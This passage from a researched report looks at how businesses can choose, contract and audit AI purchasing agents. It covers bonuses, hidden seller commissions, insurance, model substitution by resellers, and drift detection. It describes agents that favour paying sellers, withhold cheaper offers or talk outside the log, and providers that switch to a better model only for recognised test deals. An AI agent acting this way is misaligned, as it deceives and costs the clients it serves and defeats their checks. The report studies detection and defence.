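The skilled provider needs a bonus of at least $25 and the weak one needs at least $66.67, so only the skilled provider will accept a bonus between those amounts. *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) gives a similar condition that also includes what a provider could earn elsewhere. A skilled provider that could make a $15 profit from another client would need a bonus of $43.75, so a provider that refuses $40 isn't necessarily weak.

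The sorting also depends on providers knowing how good they are. A weak provider that wrongly believes it meets the target more than half the time will accept and lose money. It may eventually withdraw, but until then the owner has a weak agent.

Luck matters less when the contract covers many purchases. Over 100 purchases, a provider needs 50 bonuses to cover its costs. The skilled provider can expect 80, give or take eight, and the weak one 30, give or take nine. On a single purchase, however, the skilled provider has a one-in-five chance of working for nothing, and a small firm may refuse the contract for that reason alone.

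A large provider may also refuse any custom contract from a small client because reviewing it isn't worth a lawyer's time. A household usually has to choose among the terms providers already offer, so it can use this method only if some providers offer to work for a bonus.

### What a hidden commission changes

Now suppose some providers secretly receive $15 from the seller on each purchase, whether or not the agent meets the target:

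| Provider | Expected income with a $40 bonus | Lowest bonus it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, no commission | $32 | $25.00 |
| Weak, no commission | $12 | $66.67 |
| Weak, with commission | $27 | $16.67 |
| Skilled, with commission | $47 | $6.25 |

The weak provider with a commission now expects $27, more than its $20 cost, so it accepts. Favouring the seller would probably make it miss the target more often, but it needs to meet the target only one time in eight to break even.

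Changing the size of the bonus can't fix this. The owner would have to offer less than $16.67 to keep out a weak provider that receives a commission, but the honest skilled provider needs $25. With these success rates, a simple bonus can separate the two only if the commission is below $12.50.

A penalty works better against weak providers. If the provider also has to pay the owner $20 whenever it misses the target, the honest skilled provider expects $28 and still accepts. The weak provider with a commission expects $13 and refuses. But the skilled provider with a commission expects $43 and accepts. Like the skilled but disloyal agent in the label-printer example, it can meet the target exactly and let the dealer keep whatever a loyal agent would have saved beyond that.

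To keep that provider out, the owner needs a term that costs a provider more if it takes commissions. She could ask providers to promise in the contract that they take nothing from sellers, to let an accountant check, and to pay a penalty if the promise is false. As with a legal duty of loyalty, the penalty has to be large if discovery is unlikely. If the chance of discovery were 1% per purchase, the penalty would have to exceed $1,500 to outweigh the $15 commission.

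An honest provider gives up little by signing, though the audit is inconvenient. A provider that takes commissions might drop them to get the contract, which serves the owner just as well. But the promise can't screen out a bias from the developer's training.

### Why the lowest bid is bad news

Many buyers choose a supplier by asking for bids and taking the lowest. If the owner asks providers what bonus they would need, the skilled provider with a commission can bid $6.25, while the honest skilled provider has to bid at least $25. Even the weak provider with a commission can bid less than the honest skilled one.

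Suppose five skilled providers bid, and each has a 20% chance of taking commissions. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

Any provider with a commission can underbid all the honest ones, so the lowest bid could come from a disloyal provider about two thirds of the time, compared with 20% if the owner picked a bidder at random.

The low bid saves her little compared with what she could lose. Both skilled providers earn the bonus 80% of the time, so a $6.25 bonus costs her $5 per purchase on average and a $25 bonus costs $20. In the label-printer example, the client lost $3 for every $1 the provider received in commission. At that rate, she would lose $45 to save $15.

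She may not save the $15, because a disloyal provider that knows its honest rivals need $25 can bid $24 and keep the difference. An ordinary bid therefore isn't evidence of loyalty, even though a suspiciously low one is a warning.

The owner can avoid rewarding commissions by setting the bonus herself. She could offer every provider $40, require the promise about commissions, and use test results to choose among those that accept. This costs her more than the lowest bid would, but a provider can't use money from sellers to win the contract.

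### What this implies for free agents

An agent that is free to the client is the extreme case of a low bid. If the provider spends anything to run it, that money must come from somewhere else, and sellers are an obvious source.

The main objection is that AI agents may be cheap for innocent reasons. Shahidi and colleagues note that human agents often charge a percentage of the deal, partly because the best ones are scarce. Software costs almost nothing to copy and keeps getting cheaper to run. A provider might also give its agent away to sell phones or delivery, or offer a limited free version funded by customers who pay for the full one.

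If scale and cheap computing cut the cost per purchase from $20 to $2, the honest skilled provider needs a bonus of only $2.50. But a provider with a $15 commission could then charge nothing and still make $13 per purchase, so lower costs make honest agents cheaper without removing the advantage that commissions give. A client should therefore compare the price with what the agent probably costs to run, rather than judge it by its size alone.

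How much a free agent should worry her depends on how many honest providers also have a reason to offer one. Suppose 30% of providers take commissions and all of these offer free agents. If 10% of the honest providers do so too, the chance that a free agent's provider takes commissions is

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 81%.

If half the honest providers do so, the chance is 46%, which is much less alarming but still higher than the 30% she started with.

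Some innocent explanations for free help also create conflicts of interest. For example, a provider that earns its money from delivery gains when its agent picks sellers that use its delivery service. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent's price could be high if its performance depends on how much computing it uses. Free help with buying a $50,000 machine, where extra computing might be worth paying for, is therefore harder to explain than free help with buying a $20 ink cartridge.

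### Choosing the benchmark price

A savings target needs a benchmark price from which the client measures the saving. If the provider can influence the benchmark, the bonus no longer separates good providers from bad ones.

Suppose the owner pays the bonus for any price at least 10% below the dealer's first quote. Other dealers sell the packaging machine for about $45,000, but the agent chooses a dealer that opens at $52,000 and settles for $46,800. The agent earns the bonus even though the owner pays about $1,800 more than the usual price. If tricks like this let a weak provider meet the target 80% of the time, it expects $32 and accepts the contract.

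Zhang and Zhang's basic model assumes that an agent can't manipulate the evidence that determines its pay. Without this assumption, they rely on fines for manipulation that the client detects. In this example, choosing a benchmark that the provider can't manipulate is easier than proving that the provider picked an expensive dealer on purpose.

The owner could base the target on what she paid for the same item before, adjusted for changes in market prices. Without the adjustment, every agent, however weak, would earn the bonus if prices generally fell by 10%. If she has never bought the item, she can collect quotes herself before telling the provider which dealers she has asked. Quotes are usually higher than final prices, so the target should be well below them. She also has to set the specification, or the agent could meet the target by buying a worse machine.

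A target that is too hard also fails. If the skilled provider could meet it only 40% of the time, it would expect $16 and refuse like everyone else. Providers also have reason to fear that a client will pick the benchmark after seeing the result, so both sides should agree on the method in advance, and neither should be able to change the benchmark later.

### Guarantees as signals

A provider can also offer such terms itself. A promise to pay the client $20 for every missed target costs the skilled provider an average of $4 per purchase and the weak one $14, so a weak provider has less reason to make it. The promise is worth little if the provider can't pay, so some providers insure their guarantees.

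But insurance can weaken the signal. If an insurer covers the $20 guarantee for any provider at a premium of $9, the guarantee costs skilled and weak providers the same. It remains a signal only if weak providers pay more for the insurance or can't get it. The reinsurer Munich Re says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a model's quality and stability determine the premium, and that it estimates the risk from past performance. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, ties the cost and availability of its insurance to audit results. A client can therefore learn more from the premium than from the fact that a provider is insured.

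Munich Re's product aiSure backs a guarantee that the provider gives its customers. If the AI doesn't perform as promised, Munich Re compensates them for their losses without anyone first having to establish legal liability. In February 2026 the insurer Mosaic began offering aiSure-based cover of up to 15 million euros or dollars, as Mixides (2026) reported in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*.

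Mosaic's head of AI underwriting gives examples of insurable promises in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A provider might promise that its property-valuation model will come within 10% of the final sale price, or that its fraud detector will catch 98% of fraudulent transactions. Each customer's policy has its own threshold, and a client should check how demanding it is, because a weak provider can safely guarantee a target that almost any agent would meet.

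These promises are also easier to check than a promise to bargain well. A house's eventual sale price shows how accurate the valuation was. A dealer's lowest acceptable price stays hidden, so a guarantee for a negotiator would need an independent benchmark like the one above.

Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* describes a similar warranty, which pays for the remedy if an AI product misses a threshold in the contract. Armilla, which arranges AI insurance through Lloyd's of London, calls the warranty a "credible, third-party-backed signal". One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024), an older example of the warranty's terms, set the maximum payout at the annual cost of the model and the premium at 3% to 5% of the subscription.

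For a firm that pays $50,000 a year for its agent, those terms would mean a premium of $1,500 to $2,500 and a payout of at most $50,000. In the earlier estimate, a weak agent cost a firm with 5,000 purchases $200,000 a year even at the 2% gap. The highest and lowest premiums differ by only $1,000, or 20 cents per purchase, far too little to deter a weak provider. Under these terms, the useful signal would be that Armilla had tested the model and agreed to cover it.

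The sample terms also excluded losses caused by adversarial attacks or by changes the provider made to the model that affected its performance. Negotiation is adversarial, so a client would want the contract to state that a dealer's bluff doesn't count as an attack.

A guarantee covers only the outcome named in the policy, so an agent can meet a guaranteed accuracy target and still bargain badly. Clients therefore have reason to be wary when Munich Re suggests that a guarantee can replace lengthy trials, asking why anyone would perform them "when the outcome is insured".

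### Whether insurance covers a bad bargain

Unlike a performance guarantee, liability insurance typically pays when someone makes a claim against the provider, so the client may first have to show that the provider was at fault. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a possible dispute in which the client blames the developer and the developer replies that the client set up the agent incorrectly.

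Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* covers "AI Agent Mistakes", including incorrect decisions, with limits of $25 million per insured company and $5 million per model. In one example close to the food company's situation, a procurement firm's agent falls below a target for order accuracy and orders from the wrong suppliers, and the insurance pays for the clients' extra costs. But an agent that orders the right printer from the right dealer for $4,750 has made no ordering error, even if it could have paid $4,300.

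The voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced in February 2026 that it had insurance for its agents, based on an AIUC-1 certificate and 5,835 technical tests. Its example of an insured risk is an agent that gives a customer incorrect information. Such insurance could help a client whose agent misreports a machine's specifications, but the example doesn't cover an agent that accurately reports a poor price.

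Hidden commissions are also hard to insure against, because insurers generally don't cover deliberate wrongdoing by the company they insure. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mostly public descriptions rather than the policies themselves. They found no product that claimed to cover "AI-washing", in which a company misrepresents its use of AI, and noted that liability insurance has always excluded intentional misrepresentation. A provider that lies about its commissions would probably face the same exclusion.

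The insurers' descriptions suggest the following answers, although the wording of an actual policy could change them:

| What the agent does | Performance guarantee | Provider's liability insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from the wrong supplier | Covered if the guarantee includes order accuracy | Probably covered |
| Bargains badly and misses a price target | Covered if the guarantee includes that target | Doubtful without a clear error |
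| Favours a paying seller and misses the target | Possibly covered, unless the insurer discovers the commission | Probably excluded as deliberate |
| Favours a paying seller but meets the target | Not covered | Probably excluded as deliberate |

A guarantee could compensate a client for some disloyal bargains even if nobody detects the disloyalty, because she only has to show that the agent missed its target. But it would pay nothing if a skilled agent met the target and left the seller the rest of what it could have won for her.

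A provider without insurance isn't necessarily a bad one, since some good providers may have lost cover because their insurer stopped covering AI altogether. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a report that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

None of the 26 products in Leung and colleagues' comparison is a surety bond, under which a third party pays if the provider breaks its contract. The owner of the food company can get much the same effect by having each provider deposit $20 per purchase with a neutral third party. The third party returns the money if the agent meets the target and otherwise pays it to her. For 100 purchases, the deposit would be $2,000, of which a skilled provider would expect to get back $1,600 and a weak one $600.

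## Checking that the agent delivered is the agent chosen

A client's test scores, certificates and contract terms describe one combination of model, scaffold and settings. If the provider changes the model, scaffold or settings after she signs, that evidence describes an agent she no longer has. Mittal calls this "drift", meaning that an agent's reliability changes while its advertisement stays the same.

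Two models can behave very differently in the same role. Albayaydh and Zhao ran auctions in which each agent's best strategy was to bid what the item was worth to it. One model did so in all 30 trials and another in one of 30, yet the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. A client who looked only at who won would not have noticed if one model had been swapped for the other.

### Why an agent changes after the client signs

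A provider might deliberately sell one model and run a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of replacing a 405-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one from the same family. A subtler substitute is a *quantized* copy, which stores the same parameters less precisely to save memory.

Routing is more ambiguous. To cut costs, a provider may send requests that look easy, or that arrive at busy times, to a smaller model, and the contract may allow this. If the smaller model handles 30% of the deals and wins 0.17 less of the surplus for the client, the client's average share falls by about 0.05.

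The developer can also update the model, and the provider can edit the scaffold. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, quantization and new system prompts among the changes a deployed model can undergo. These changes include both improvements and accidents. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the version of Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt three times in 2025. Two of these incidents were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

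### How often resellers serve a different model

The best evidence on substitution comes from companies that sell access to models through an API, which lets other software send prompts and receive answers. The provider of a negotiating agent may buy access from one of these companies, so it could receive a substitute model without knowing.

Cai and colleagues tested whether a customer could detect that a provider had substituted a different model. They set up the substitutes themselves, so their study doesn't show how common substitution is. Classifiers trained on each model's writing could not distinguish four models from their quantized copies, scoring about 50%. Asking a model to identify itself was unreliable because a system prompt could make it give another name. A statistical comparison of two sets of answers worked better on larger models, but not when the provider used the substitute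 for only 20% of requests.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for substitution in the market by studying "shadow APIs", resellers that offer leading models where the developers don't sell them, without documenting the source of their access. They found 17 shadow APIs, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and audited eight models at each of three popular ones.

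*Fingerprinting* identifies a model by sending it a set of questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases tested, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. In another three, the closest match was the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from the official model's. At two resellers, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of the resellers charged OpenAI's full price for it.

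When the researchers tried the method on services whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. With 3% of honest cases flagged, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one failure on average. A failure isn't always a downgrade, since in four of the 11 failures the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised.

Passing the check doesn't guarantee quality either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, but it answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% when bought from Google. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off its reasoning to save money. A negotiating agent could lose much of its skill in the same way while still running on the right model.

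Higher prices did not predict better results, although 24 cases are too few to rule out a modest relationship. The 46% failure rate shouldn't be applied to established providers, since unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17 resellers.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways, which give customers access to several developers' models through one account. They collected 275 answers for each model and used a classifier to identify which model had probably written each one. Nine of the gateways offered GPT-5:

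| Where the researchers bought GPT-5 | Answers classified as GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 97% |
| Five gateways | 89% to 97% |
| Four gateways | 13% to 71% |

These percentages don't directly measure how often a gateway used GPT-5, because the classifier makes mistakes and a gateway's settings could affect the answers. Still, 13% is hard to explain without substitution.

Lin and colleagues also tested memory in conversations of 25 turns. GPT-4o recalled the user's details at all 15 checkpoints when the researchers bought it directly, but at only six when they used one gateway, which may have dropped part of the conversation or switched models. An agent with this problem could forget a dealer's earlier offer. Another gateway charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied. The researchers found no gateway that disclosed such practices in its public documents.

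### Updates behind an unchanged name

Chauvin and colleagues measured how often models change while keeping the same name. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 services from ten companies and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that the model or its software has changed.

They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. If changes arrive at random, a service has about a 58% chance of at least one in a year. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year for the hosting company Fireworks to zero for OpenAI's 19 services. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, so a client choosing one should ask who hosts it as well as which model it is.

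The test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and the researchers counted only large shifts. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

### Pinned versions

A *pinned version* is a model name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, that should always refer to the same model. The client can ask the provider to specify the pinned version, scaffold version and reasoning effort in the contract, and to give notice before changing any of them.

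Fixing the model version and prompt in the contract costs almost nothing and makes a silent change a breach, but it doesn't help the client detect the breach. It also delays improvements, and the version can't stay fixed forever because developers eventually retire old models. The client doesn't have to share any private information, but the provider may want to keep its prompts secret. It could instead give her a hash, a short code that changes whenever the prompt file does, though the hash can't prove that the provider uses that file.

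### Repeating the practice negotiations

A client can check whether her agent still bargains well by repeating the negotiations she used to choose it. Suppose a firm has 200 practice deals and repeats all of them. As in the earlier tests, the differences between two runs of the same case have a standard deviation of 0.25. The average difference then has a standard error of

0.25 ÷ √200 = 0.018,

so a fall of more than about 0.035 is unlikely to be chance. The check has an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 0.05. If the agent's share drops from 0.69 to 0.64, the firm should investigate, but a drop to 0.67 could easily be bad luck.

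At $10 per negotiation, each check costs $2,000. Suppose the firm makes 5,000 purchases a year with an average surplus of $400. A fall of 0.05 costs it $20 per deal, or $100,000 a year. Suppose also that a harmful change of this size happens once every five years on average.

With k checks a year, such a change lasts about 0.75 ÷ k years before the firm detects it. That is half an interval until the next check, plus a quarter of an interval because a check misses the change one time in five. The expected loss is therefore

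0.2 × $100,000 × 0.75 ÷ k = $15,000 ÷ k.

| Checks a year | Cost of checks | Expected loss before detection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $15,000 | $17,000 |
| 3 | $6,000 | $5,000 | $11,000 |
| 12 | $24,000 | $1,250 | $25,250 |

Three checks a year are about right for this firm, or about six if harmful changes happened every year. The firm should also run the test whenever the provider announces an update.

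A small firm could repeat 20 practice deals for $200, but it could reliably detect only a fall of about 0.16 in the agent's average result. That is enough to notice a switch to a much weaker model. Even 200 deals may not reveal that a weaker model is occasionally used. If a model that wins 0.17 less per deal handles 10% of deals, the average falls by only 0.017, which would take about 1,700 practice deals to detect.

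A provider could also learn to recognise the practice deals and use the better model for them, which Cai and colleagues call "benchmark evasion". The firm could use 200 new cases each time, but without identical cases to compare, the smallest fall it could reliably detect would rise to about 0.07. A reasonable compromise is to keep the structure of each case but change the names, the wording and the scale of the prices. The firm should also invent the price limits, since the provider can read them.

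### Comparing outputs with a reference copy

A statistical comparison is often a cheaper way to detect a change of model, because the prompts can be very short. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask models for random numbers or strings. Different models produce different patterns in response, which help to identify them. When a substitute model handled 30% of requests, the method detected it 85% of the time on average and wrongly flagged honest services 1.7% of the time. These results cover only pairs of models that the method could distinguish well.

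A difference from the reference copy is not proof of cheating. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared companies that offered the same model and found measurable differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to quantization and differences in software. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest companies also choose different default prompts and randomness settings, usually without documenting them.

The method does not cover changes in reasoning effort because a reseller that charges by the amount of text makes no extra profit from reducing that effort. A client who pays per deal has more reason to worry about such reductions because her provider keeps whatever it saves on reasoning.

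She may also be unable to run the comparison herself. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that customers of commercial services typically see only a fixed interface and can't control how the model produces its answers. A negotiating agent's scaffold may change or block a request for random numbers. The client may therefore need the provider to give an auditor direct access to the model.

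The cost of checking depends on whether the service returns probabilities for its output as well as the text. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks with their one-letter prompt, which need those probabilities, would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for a method that needs only text. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned the probabilities. Neither kind of check has to expose the client's purchases. A firm could run the cheap test often and repeat its 200 practice deals only when the test finds a change.

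### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run a model in a protected area and sign a statement identifying the software and model files they loaded. This *hardware attestation* shows which model ran. Unlike the signed test results that Mittal proposes, it does not show how well the model bargains.

Running the model in a protected area of the processor allows the strongest check against a swapped model, since the provider can't pass by imitating the right model's answers. Cai and colleagues measured how much this slows a small Llama model on one Nvidia processor. The protected area reduced the text produced per second by about 3% with 64 requests at once and by 15% with a single request.

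The provider has to adopt the system, and someone has to publish a trustworthy record of what the correct files look like. The developer of a closed model may not want to publish one. The client also has to trust the processor's manufacturer. If the attestation covers only the model, the provider can still change the scaffold, and a biased prompt can run on genuine software. With suitable settings, though, the protected area can keep the client's price limits private even from the provider.

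### What the client's own logs can show

A log of offers and messages is the most useful of these checks for testing loyalty. Albayaydh and Zhao propose a format that labels each message as an offer, counter-offer, acceptance, rejection or disclosure, so that code can check the message before it reaches the other side. A client could use the same labels in her records. Her own system should save the messages as they pass, for example through an email address she controls, because a provider could edit a log it keeps.

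Suppose the food company's agent reports that $47,000 was the best price for the packaging machine, but the log shows that another dealer offered the same machine for $44,500. The agent never told the owner about that offer. It may have had a good reason, such as the cheaper dealer's late delivery date, and the owner can now ask. Simple code can flag every purchase that cost more than another offer for the same item.

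The log also shows which sellers the agent never approached. Suppose ten dealers sell the machine, four of them pay the provider, and the agent contacts three. If it chose at random, the chance that all three pay would be

(4 ÷ 10) × (3 ÷ 9) × (2 ÷ 8) = 3.3%.

One such purchase is weak evidence, because the paying dealers may respond faster or be the only ones that let agents in. A repeated pattern would be much harder to explain.

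The agent might also communicate outside the log. The owner can check for this by occasionally asking the losing dealers what they offered. A dealer whose cheaper offer never reached her has good reason to tell her.

Storing the messages costs little, and a firm doesn't need to read them all. If an agent withholds a better offer in 10% of purchases, reading 30 randomly chosen logs gives a 96% chance of finding at least one case. At 15 minutes per log, that takes seven and a half hours. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also recommend saving the model's name, response times and the amount of text used so that an auditor can later look for signs of a swap, though the name is only what the provider reports.

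Logs carry the greatest privacy risk of these checks because they can contain the client's price limits, dealers' confidential quotes and employees' names. The client should restrict who can read them, delete them after a set period and remove unnecessary details before sending them to an auditor. Even when the log is complete, an agent that contacts every seller and passes on every offer can favour one of them by conceding too early.
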